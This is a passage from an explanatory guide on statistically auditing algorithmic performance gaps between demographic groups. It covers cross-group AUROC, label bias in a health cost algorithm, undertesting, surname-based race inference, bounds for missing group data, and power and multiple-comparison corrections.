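Here t is the operating threshold. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm subtracts a ninth of the value of finding a true case. For the invented system at the start, net benefit is then 17.7 per 100 people in the larger group. In the smaller group it is 15.8 in the version where the system finds nearly all the true cases, but only 7.8 in the version where it misses half of them. Flagging everyone in the smaller group would give 11.1, so in the second version that group would be better off if doctors ignored the system and treated everyone as high risk. The accuracy gap was 25 points in both versions,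 so it couldn't have distinguished them.

Net benefit depends on prevalence too. It can never exceed the share of people who have the condition, so it will usually be lower in a group where the disease is rare. It's fairer to measure, within each group, how much the model improves on flagging everyone or no one. Someone must also decide how many false alarms are acceptable to find one case, and patients in different groups may not agree on that number.

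### Why the overall AUROC isn't an average

An auditor who combines results often wants to know how group figures relate to the overall one. For measures that statisticians call collapsible, the overall figure is a weighted average of the group figures. Overall accuracy weights each group's accuracy by group size, and overall sensitivity weights each group's sensitivity by its number of true cases. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) notes that definitions vary on whether the weights must be the groups' shares of the population. It also gives an example of a measure that isn't collapsible at all, the odds ratio, which is similar in two parts of a population but almost twice as large in the whole.

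Matos, Van Calster and three co-authors studied the collapsibility of 15 measures in *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2026). Even a measure built from collapsible parts can fail to be collapsible. For example, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If a model flags everyone in one group and no one in another, its balanced accuracy is 50% in each group. But its overall balanced accuracy is close to 100% if nearly all the ill people are in the first group and nearly all the healthy people are in the second.

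AUROC isn't collapsible because it describes pairs of people. As *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) explains, an auditor can't calculate it for each person and then take the average. In a mixed population, many pairs consist of an ill person from one group and a healthy person from another. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure for these pairs, the cross-group AUROC or xAUC. The overall figure is a weighted sum over every combination of groups g and h:

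AUROC = Σ (share of all ill people who are in g) × (share of all healthy people who are in h) × AUROC(g, h)

AUROC(g, h) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person from g scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person from h. When g and h are the same group, it is that group's ordinary AUROC. The table applies the formula to groups A and B from the prevalence example, with invented AUROCs for a model that generally gives group A higher scores.

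| Ill person from | Healthy person from | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 37% | 0.80 |
| A | B | 43% | 0.95 |
| B | A | 9% | 0.52 |
| B | B | 11% | 0.80 |
| Either | Either | 100% | 0.84 |

The overall AUROC is higher than that of either group because the model ranks so many pairs correctly just by scoring group A higher. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) points out that inconsistent rankings between groups can instead lower the overall figure, even if the model ranks people well within each group.

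The usual AUROC gap between A and B is zero, but an ill person from group B has only a 52% chance of scoring higher than a healthy person from group A. If a hospital gives its few specialist appointments to the highest-scoring patients, ill people in group B will often lose out to healthy people in group A. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) therefore reports both the difference between the groups' own AUROCs and the difference between the two cross-group figures, which is 0.43 here.

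Calibrated scores are usually lower in a group where the disease is rarer, so that second gap doesn't prove there is a fault. Kallus and Zhou describe other researchers who would keep calibrated scores for this reason and leave the final decision to human experts. The number of cross-group figures also grows quickly with the number of groups, reaching 90 for ten groups. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues propose a simpler measure of how a model ranks each group against everyone else.

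### When the better model depends on the mix of people

The cross-group pairs can also mislead someone choosing between two models. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) proved in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that the model with the higher AUROC in every group can still have the lower AUROC overall.

One of their constructions has three groups, with half the people in each group ill. The first model ranks people perfectly within each group, but scores everyone in group 3 above everyone in group 2, and everyone in group 2 above everyone in group 1. The second model has an AUROC of 0.71 within each group and in any mixture of them. If the groups are the same size, a third of the pairs of one ill and one healthy person come from within a single group. The first model ranks all of those pairs correctly but only half of the rest, so its overall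 AUROC is 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. Its AUROC is therefore higher than the second model's in every group, but lower overall. Testing the groups two at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the first model's AUROC is at least 0.75 in any mixture of two.

Movahhedrad and colleagues give a formula for the difference between two models in any mix:

Difference = Σ q(g) × q(h) × π(g) × (1 − π(h)) × d(g, h) / (p × (1 − p))

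Here q is a group's share of the population, π is its prevalence and p is the overall prevalence. d(g, h) is the first model's advantage on pairs with an ill person from group g and a healthy person from group h. The formula multiplies the shares of two groups, so results for extreme mixes don't determine the results in between. The paper also proves that, with an unlimited number of groups, deciding whether one model wins in every mix belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. With four groups or fewer, the answer can be calculated exactly.

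To see whether such reversals occur in practice, the researchers compared 35 methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers, using 11,019 answers from four sets of questions. In 239 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method did better on every set in the half of the data reserved for confirmation. In 66 of those 239 pairs, the other method did better on some mix of the four sets. All 66 reversals disappeared after they adjusted each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every set. The results also depended on what counted as a correct answer. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 appeared again in the second half under all three definitions they tried.

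A test on image recognition produced fewer reversals. The researchers compared four ways of scoring an image classifier's confidence, two at a time and at three levels of distortion. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, one score did better in all four families of distortion, and it also did better in every mix of the families. The groups in these tests were sets of questions and kinds of image distortion, so the results don't show how often reversals happen with groups of patients or job applicants. They do show that doing better in every group doesn't guarantee doing better overall. Hospitals that share a model have different mixes of patients, so one hospital's overall AUROC may not apply to another, even if the model works the same way for each group at both hospitals.

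The right summary depends on how people will use the scores. If each hospital ranks only its own patients, the auditor can average the hospitals' separate AUROCs. If a region keeps one waiting list, pairs of patients from different hospitals also matter, so the auditor needs the overall AUROC. Movahhedrad and colleagues say that the auditor should then declare the plausible mixes before seeing the results, because picking a convenient range afterwards changes the claim.

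### Fixing the measure and the tolerable gap in advance

The same applies to every other choice in an audit. In the British face search test, an auditor who could choose the threshold and the measure afterwards could have set the threshold at 0.90, reported only false matches and found no gap, even though the software missed far more Black men than Asian men at that threshold.

To prevent this, the auditor should first identify the decision the system informs and the error that does the most harm, then write down the measure that captures that error. A cancer screening audit might use sensitivity as its main measure and report specificity beside it. The plan should also name the groups and the threshold. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and compared each group with everyone outside it. Comparing a group with the whole population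 makes the gap look smaller because the population includes the group. If the group makes up 40% of the population, a ten-point gap with everyone else becomes a six-point gap with the whole population.

The size of the tolerable gap is harder to justify. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) allowed differences of up to 0.05 in AUROC and 10 points in the share of readmissions that the model missed. The model passed easily. Across 62,285 records, the largest gap in AUROC was 0.030, between patients with different insurance, and the largest gap in missed readmissions was 3.4 points, between racial and ethnic groups. But the model performed about equally poorly for every racial and ethnic group, missing 37% to 41% of readmissions in each. It would also have passed if it had missed 39% in one group and 48% in another.

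A tolerance is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of people. If the pooled data contain 100 true cases from the group with lower sensitivity, a ten-point gap means the system misses ten more of them than it would at the other group's rate. Clinicians and patients can discuss whether ten more missed cancers, or ten more missed follow-up calls, would be acceptable. The auditor also has to allow for sampling error, since a small group's measured gap can exceed the tolerance, or stay within it, by chance.

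A limit on the gap should come with a minimum level of performance for each group, so that a model can't pass by being equally poor for everyone. If the developer changes the model to narrow a gap, the plan also needs a limit on how much performance may be lost. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* sets this limit in advance, as the largest acceptable loss of overall AUROC. A large loss in a small group can have little effect on overall AUROC, so it would be safer to limit the loss for each group as well.

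## Missing or misleading records of outcomes and group membership

To measure a performance gap, an auditor needs to know each person's true outcome and group, as well as the system's output. Deployers' records of both the outcome and the group are often wrong or missing. As a result, an auditor who chooses the right measure and collects thousands of cases can still report a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Adding more sites won't help if their records are all misleading in the same way.

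### When cost stood in for need

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used.

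Obermeyer and his colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to compare the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its care management programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which its developer treated as a measure of need. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that spending is a convenient summary of a person's medical needs because many data sets include it and the figures don't need cleaning. Cost also mattered in its own right because the programme was partly meant to save money.

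| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for both Black and white patients when judged by cost. The gap appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to health records. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic illness, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost on average $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can make it hard to reach a doctor or take time off work, and distrust or doctors' prejudices can also reduce the care people get.

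To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' discretion had done little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% under random enrolment within each score level.

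The researchers then trained three models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused much of the gap. The company repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

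Researchers use the term label bias when the reference label is systematically wrong for one group. Pooling cost records from every insurer in the country would only have confirmed that the algorithm predicted cost well. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may have missed more of their illnesses and made the gap look smaller than it was.

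Obermeyer returned to the subject in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. It covers bias in the AI used to manage patients' care and the health care industry's progress since the study.

### Illnesses that nobody tested for

A hospital's records include an illness only if someone looked for it. Developers often count untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for others. Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference in testing rates between patients at equal risk.

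One study examined about 418,000 admissions to an American medical centre. For seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to be tested. This doesn't prove undertesting, because the groups may not have been equally ill. But any undertesting would matter for sepsis models, which often take their labels from tests like these.

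Chang and colleagues also simulated patients whose true condition they knew, and trained models on the test results alone. Undertesting the higher-risk group created a gap in AUROC, which grew as more of its cases went unrecorded. Undertesting the lower-risk group created only a small gap, at most 0.01, because there were fewer cases to miss. When the groups had the same characteristics and risks, undertesting created no gap, because the model could not distinguish the groups.

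In another simulation, the two groups had different signs of illness, as heart attacks can present differently in women and men. The performance gap between them grew when doctors' reasons for testing matched the real signs less well in one group. If doctors always test the highest-risk patients first, a model can still learn to rank patients correctly from incomplete records.

In the simulation, the researchers could score the models against the truth, but an auditor usually has only the same incomplete test results. Suppose a group has 100 ill people and the model flags 60 of them. Doctors test 54 of those 60 because they also look ill to the doctors, but test only 6 of the 40 the model missed. The records then contain 60 confirmed cases, 54 of which the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 90% when it is really 60%. If the true figure for everyone else is 90%, the 30-point gap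 doesn't appear in the records.

Undertesting can also make a model appear to perform differently between groups when it doesn't. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, and a model flags 80 ill and 90 healthy people in each group. Doctors test everyone in the first group but only half of the ill people in the second, regardless of the model's output, and the untested ill people are recorded as healthy. The positive predictive value is 47% in the first group but appears to be 24% in the second, because 40 correct flags are counted as false alarms. Measured sensitivity is 80% in both groups.

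More records of the same kind can't correct either error, but testing a random sample of untested patients could, if the hospital is willing to pay for it. Chang and colleagues also suggest statistical methods that estimate, for each group, how high a patient's risk must be before doctors order a test. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring sensitivity at a hospital that routinely tests everyone, though its patients may differ from those elsewhere.

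### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and an employer doesn't see how a rejected candidate would have done the job. In these cases, the system's decisions determine which outcomes the auditor can see. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 700 applicants in each group would repay.

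| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 270 |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 90% | 90% |
| Rejected but would have repaid (unknown to the lender) | 160 | 430 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved | 77% | 39% |

The lender's records show the same repayment rate for both groups, although creditworthy people in group B are half as likely to get a loan. From those records alone, the share of creditworthy people approved in group B could be anywhere from 28% (if every rejected applicant would have repaid) to 100% (if none would have).

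The lender could narrow this range by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Data from several organisations can also help, because another lender with a lower threshold may have lent to similar people. However, its applicants may differ in ways that neither lender records.

A system's output can also change the outcome. If a hospital acts on a warning and prevents the illness, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. If the hospital responds to warnings faster for one group, the system will seem to raise more false alarms in that group. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked whether the care programme had improved patients' health enough to distort their comparison, and ruled out a large effect.

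### Labels that record someone's opinion

Some reference labels are another person's judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring algorithms that predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect race and gender bias, and policing algorithms that predict recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch.

Suppose two groups each have 100 workers, of whom 60 are good at the job. Supervisors rate all 60 as good in the first group but only 40 of them in the second. An algorithm that copied the supervisors exactly would have no errors when judged against their ratings, though it would miss a third of the good workers in the second group. An algorithm that identified every good worker would look worse, because a third of its selections in the second group, and none in the first, would count as errors.

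So the audit would favour the less fair algorithm. To detect this, the auditor needs a label from another source, such as a work sample that assessors grade without knowing who produced it. In medicine, a biopsy result can serve the same purpose when the usual label is one radiologist's reading. If the gap changes with the label, the auditor should report both results, because averaging them would hide the disagreement, and explain which label is closer to the outcome that matters.

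### Asking people or asking someone who already knows

The most direct way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them, and researchers usually test other methods against self-reported answers. But deployers often can't ask, or don't get an answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers lack race and ethnicity data for most members, partly because the data is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination.

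If people who expect poor treatment are more likely to leave demographic questions blank, the remaining records may not represent the group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested the effect of removing race and sex labels from complete data, sometimes at random and sometimes not. The missing labels changed both the gaps the audit reported and the remedy it recommended. But results can also change between runs when no labels are missing, so the paper recommends measuring that variation before attributing a change to missing labels.

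A third party, such as a statistics office, may already have records of people's group membership. A deployer can send it identifiers and outcomes, and the third party can match them to its records and return only totals for each group, so the deployer never learns any individual's group. This requires an identifier that appears in both sets of records, which Kallus and colleagues say often doesn't exist. People also have to trust the organisation that does the matching.

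### Inferring race from a name and address

When neither option works, auditors in the United States often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, which the census publishes, and then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

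Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area contains 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for white people. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.003), or about 73%.

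The method assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. The census also publishes figures only for surnames that occur at least 100 times and only for a few broad racial categories.

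Regulators used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement. Critics objected because the method seemed to exaggerate gaps in mortgage data, where lenders do record race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this can happen. In its example, 70 of 100 loan applicants in a rich neighbourhood belong to the advantaged group, compared with 30 of 100 in a poor one. An auditor who knows only the neighbourhood can either assign everyone there to the more likely group or count each applicant fractionally, for example as 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

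The first two cases in the table are theirs, and the third reverses the second. In the second case, the approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 80% for the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one.

| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap with whole assignment | Gap with fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area and no one in the poor area | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
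| Favours the disadvantaged group by 10 points within each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours the advantaged group by 10 points within each area | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Whole assignment exaggerates the gap in all three cases because it treats everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged, and wealth also affects approval. Fractional counting gives the exact gap if neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group, but it understates the gap if the lender favours advantaged applicants over their disadvantaged neighbours. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because investigations are often trying to find such unequal treatment.

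Chen, Kallus and colleagues found errors in the same directions in about 17 million real mortgage applications, using location as the only proxy for race and ethnicity. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting each applicant fractionally across groups understated them. Requiring a higher probability before assigning an applicant to a group increased the overstatement. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%.

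Fractional counting with BISG also gave a smaller gap in approval rates for small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports a gap of 1.4 percentage points with this method, compared with 2.3 points when researchers inferred race from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, so it doesn't establish the true gap.

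Assigning each person wholly to one group exaggerates gaps because of differences between areas. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proved that, within an area, this method shrinks the gap if the outcome doesn't depend on people's names once their race and area are known. For example, if 10% of the people assigned to one group and 20% of those assigned to the other are in the wrong group, a true gap of 20 points appears as 14. An audit of a whole country contains both errors, and either can be larger.

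Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about regression, which compares groups after adjusting for other factors. Because each inferred group includes people from other groups, its estimated effect mixes the true effects of several groups. This tends to pull the results towards those of the majority. But in data on North Carolina voters and car insurance premiums, the errors also varied with local racial make-up and income, which could make a gap look larger or smaller even when race was guessed with high accuracy.

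One correction, BIRDiE, uses surnames as evidence about race in addition to the BISG probabilities. Like the proof by Chasalow and colleagues, it assumes that a name can affect the outcome only through race and location. This assumption is plausible for a blood test but doubtful for software that reads the names on job applications.

Chasalow and colleagues also made the approach usable where no census table of names exists. Instead of the table, they use lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate, and they learn how names relate to groups from where people live. A list alone would be misleading. For example, their list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The method performed well on American voter files with self-reported race and on a Lebanese voter register that records religious sect, so auditors may be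 able to use it in many more countries.

### How far the proxies leave the answer open

Kallus and colleagues showed that, without strong assumptions, proxies for group membership generally can't give a single correct figure for a gap. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, and another with proxies and groups. If the proxy is neighbourhood and the decisions are loan approvals, for example, neither dataset shows how approvals in a neighbourhood were split between groups. Many different gaps fit both datasets, so Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range.

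In the third case above, the lender approved 77 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 23 of the 100 in the poor one. The advantaged group could have received as few as 47 of those approvals or as many as 93. Each group has 100 applicants, so the true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of the disadvantaged group to 86 points against it. The fractional estimate of 22 points does not show this uncertainty. In the first case, the gap must be exactly 40 points, because everyone in a neighbourhood got the same decision.

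A proxy can therefore narrow the range by predicting either the group or the decision more accurately. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) applies this idea to a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations but not their race. It combines the bank's records with outside demographic data and calculates which gaps are consistent with both. For an automated system, an auditor may be able to use all the inputs as proxies, since together they completely determine the decision. But the outside data must then contain those same inputs along with people's groups, which is a demanding requirement for a public dataset.

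### Bounds when some people have no recorded group

Often the deployer knows most people's group and lacks it for the rest. Suppose an employer's software selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and another x applicants have no recorded group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the software selected none of them, and highest if all x belong to it and the software selected every one:

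s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

No other split gives a more extreme rate. Each additional unselected member lowers the rate, and each additional selected member raises it or leaves it at 100%.

Suppose the software selected 40 of a group's 100 known members, a selection rate of 40%. If the comparison rate is 50%, the employer would report an impact ratio of 0.80. But suppose the group membership of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 belong to this group, its true selection rate could range from 27%, if none of them were selected, to 60%, if all of them were. The impact ratio could then range from 0.53 to 1.20. At the upper end, this group would have the higher selection rate, and the other group would have an impact ratio of 0.83.

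This calculation holds the comparison group's rate fixed. If the comparison group also has 100 known members, and some applicants of unknown group may belong to it, the range widens slightly to between 0.52 and 1.30.

Pooling doesn't narrow the range. Ten employers with these same figures would together have 1,000 known members, 400 of them selected, and 500 applicants whose group is unknown, which gives the same bounds. The range would be even wider for a small group, since the applicants whose group is unknown could easily outnumber its known members. This matters for the hiring audits that New York City requires, where some applicants' race or sex is unknown.

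The employer can narrow the range most easily with data it already has, because it knows which of the 50 applicants of unknown group its software selected. If the software selected 20 of them, at most 30 unselected people can lower the group's rate and at most 20 selected people can raise it. The rate is then between 40 / 130 and 60 / 120. With the comparison rate still at 0.5, the ratio is between 0.62 and 1.00.

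Information about group membership can also narrow the range. If reliable outside records showed that no more than 10 of the 50 could belong to the group, the ratio would be between 0.73 and 0.91, even if the employer didn't know whom the software selected. The employer could also ask a random sample of the unknown applicants whether they belong to the group. If most of them answered, this would replace part of the worst-case range with ordinary sampling error.

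An auditor who reports only 0.80 assumes that the missing applicants resemble the known ones. That may be true if a computer fault deleted the answers. It's less plausible if people chose not to answer, and the employer's records can't show whether it's true. The worst case is also usually unlikely, so the auditor should report both the estimate and the bounds, and say what is known about why the data are missing.

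The same bounds apply to sensitivity if the auditor counts only true cases. If a model found 16 of 20 known cases in a group, and 10 more cases have no recorded group, its sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

### Whether collecting the data is worth the risk

Each of these remedies requires more information about people, often about their race, religion or health. Someone could steal that information, a later owner of the company could misuse it, or a manager could use it to discriminate. People who refuse to give it may have good reasons, and they have no obligation to accept the risk for an audit that might help their group.

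But leaving out data on group membership doesn't prevent unequal results. The health care algorithm ignored race and still ranked Black patients below equally ill white ones, and researchers could show this only because the hospital had recorded race. Not collecting the data also gives limited protection against someone who wants to discriminate, since anyone with names and addresses can infer race. The newer name lists make it possible to infer membership in other ethnic and religious groups too, including in countries where exposure could be dangerous.

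Inferring people's group membership carries privacy risks because they can't refuse or correct a guess they don't know about. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that uses BISG probabilities to calculate group totals without assigning a race to any individual. This avoids storing a label that someone could misuse, but a stored probability of 98% reveals almost as much, so the probabilities need protection too.

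The case for collecting group data is strongest when the amount of data is small and its use is narrow. An auditor rarely needs everyone's race, and a voluntary sample may be enough, especially if a separate organisation holds the answers, uses them only for the audit, returns only totals and then deletes them. Technical methods can also combine totals from several sites without revealing individual records, though someone must still know each person's group. If even a small sample would put people in danger, as a list of members of a persecuted religion might, the auditor should accept wide bounds and publish them.

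## Estimating performance in small groups

Even when every outcome and group label is correct, chance can make a system's measured performance for a small group very different from its true performance for that group. An auditor needs to know how large that error could be and whether there is enough data to detect a gap.

### How uncertain a small group's result is

Suppose a model finds 32 of a group's 40 true cases, a sensitivity of 80%. Another 40 patients from the same group might have given 70% or 90%. Auditors express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For a share p measured on n cases, the simplest formula is:

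p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 40 true cases from a group, the confidence interval for the model's sensitivity is 68% to 92%, so the model could be missing almost a third of the group's cases or fewer than a tenth. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition. If a tenth of the group has it, the hospital needs about 400 patients from the group to get 40 cases. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many patients.

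| True cases | Found by the model | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | 68% to 92% | 65% to 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 78% to 82% | 77% to 82% |

A sensitivity of 105% is impossible, so the simple formula is unreliable when there are few cases. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values by including only the true values that could plausibly have produced the observed result. The difference is largest when a model finds every case. If a hospital has two true cases from a group and the model finds both, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%.

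*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Wilson intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and the bootstrap for AUROC. The bootstrap draws 1,000 random samples from the group's records, allowing repeats, and calculates the AUROC of each. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. With very few cases, the bootstrap is unreliable too, because every sample reuses the same few patients.

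### How many cases it takes to find a gap

A gap is less certain than either group's own figure, because chance affects both. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size. To detect a difference between true sensitivities p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about this many true cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

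For a drop from 90% to 80%, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. If the larger group has 1,000 cases, the smaller one still needs about 135. The hospital in the earlier example sees two true cases a year from its minority group, so it would take a century to collect 200. Together, the fifty hospitals that use the same model would collect that many in two years.

A site with 20 cases in each group has only about a 14% chance of detecting that ten-point drop. The gap would need to be about 36 points for the site to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the model finds 18 of 20 cases in one group and 16 of 20 in the other, the interval for the gap runs from 12 points in favour of the second group to 32 points against it. A report of "no significant difference" would be true, but the result is also compatible with a very large gap. An auditor who wants to show that a gap is small should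 check that the whole interval lies within the tolerance set beforehand.

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme result would not be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be before a difference in selection rates can be significant. If software rejects 90% of all applicants, a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. By a rough calculation, the chance that 35 applicants would all be rejected at the general rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual limit in each direction for a two-sided test. With 20 applicants, the chance is 12%.

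### False alarms from many comparisons

Auditors usually compare many groups. If they run 40 tests at the 5% level and no real gap exists, they will get two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A search for groups that nobody named in advance can involve far more comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00125. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true gap. The correction keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting the drop from 90% to 80% takes about 410 cases in each group instead of 200.

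Many auditors instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that aren't real. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, an auditor testing 40 gaps at a 5% rate ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k × 0.05 / 40. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.003, 0.0045 and 0.02, and the rest are larger than their limits. The first five limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and 0.00625, so the auditor reports four gaps, compared with two under Bonferroni. False discovery rate control suits a first screening, when someone will investigate each reported gap and can tolerate an occasional false lead.

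Either correction needs trustworthy p-values. A permutation test can provide them for any measure of performance. The test keeps everyone's scores and outcomes fixed, shuffles the group labels at random thousands of times, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. If 1% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

However, shuffling makes the groups alike in every respect, not just in how well the system works for them. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that the test can therefore raise too many false alarms. Suppose a model predicts medical costs with the same average error for a group of 50 people as for 950 others, but the errors in the small group are twice as spread out. By their formula, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would do so about 28% of the time. To correct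 this, they divide the gap by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in each shuffle.

### A worked audit and its blind spots

*KAISEN* combines a permutation test with false discovery rate control. The audit covers 16 simulated diseases and 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, with 12,000 patients in each simulated cohort. For each disease and characteristic, it finds the largest equalised odds difference between any two groups. It then shuffles group labels 5,000 times, but only among patients with the same outcome, so the number of ill people in each group stays the same. Finally, it applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method across all the tests.

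The audit also reports a minimum detectable effect for each characteristic, meaning the smallest gap it would have an 80% chance of finding:

Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / n)

Here n is the number of true cases in the smallest group, and 0.30 is an assumed rate. The table gives averages over the 16 diseases.

| Characteristic | Largest gap | True cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
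|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 54 points | 7 | 67 points | 16 |
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security but was significant in fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had so few cases. The audit found no significant gap for age, but it would probably have missed one of 20 points. A report that listed only significant gaps would make age look as safe as sex, for which the measured gap was small.

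The minimum detectable effect is only a guide, since the gap for area deprivation was below it and still significant in every disease. One likely reason is that the formula counts only true cases in the smallest group, while a gap can also come from false alarms, which the audit measures on many more people. Even so, dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect predicted the number of diseases in which it was significant better than the gap alone did, raising the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.78 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

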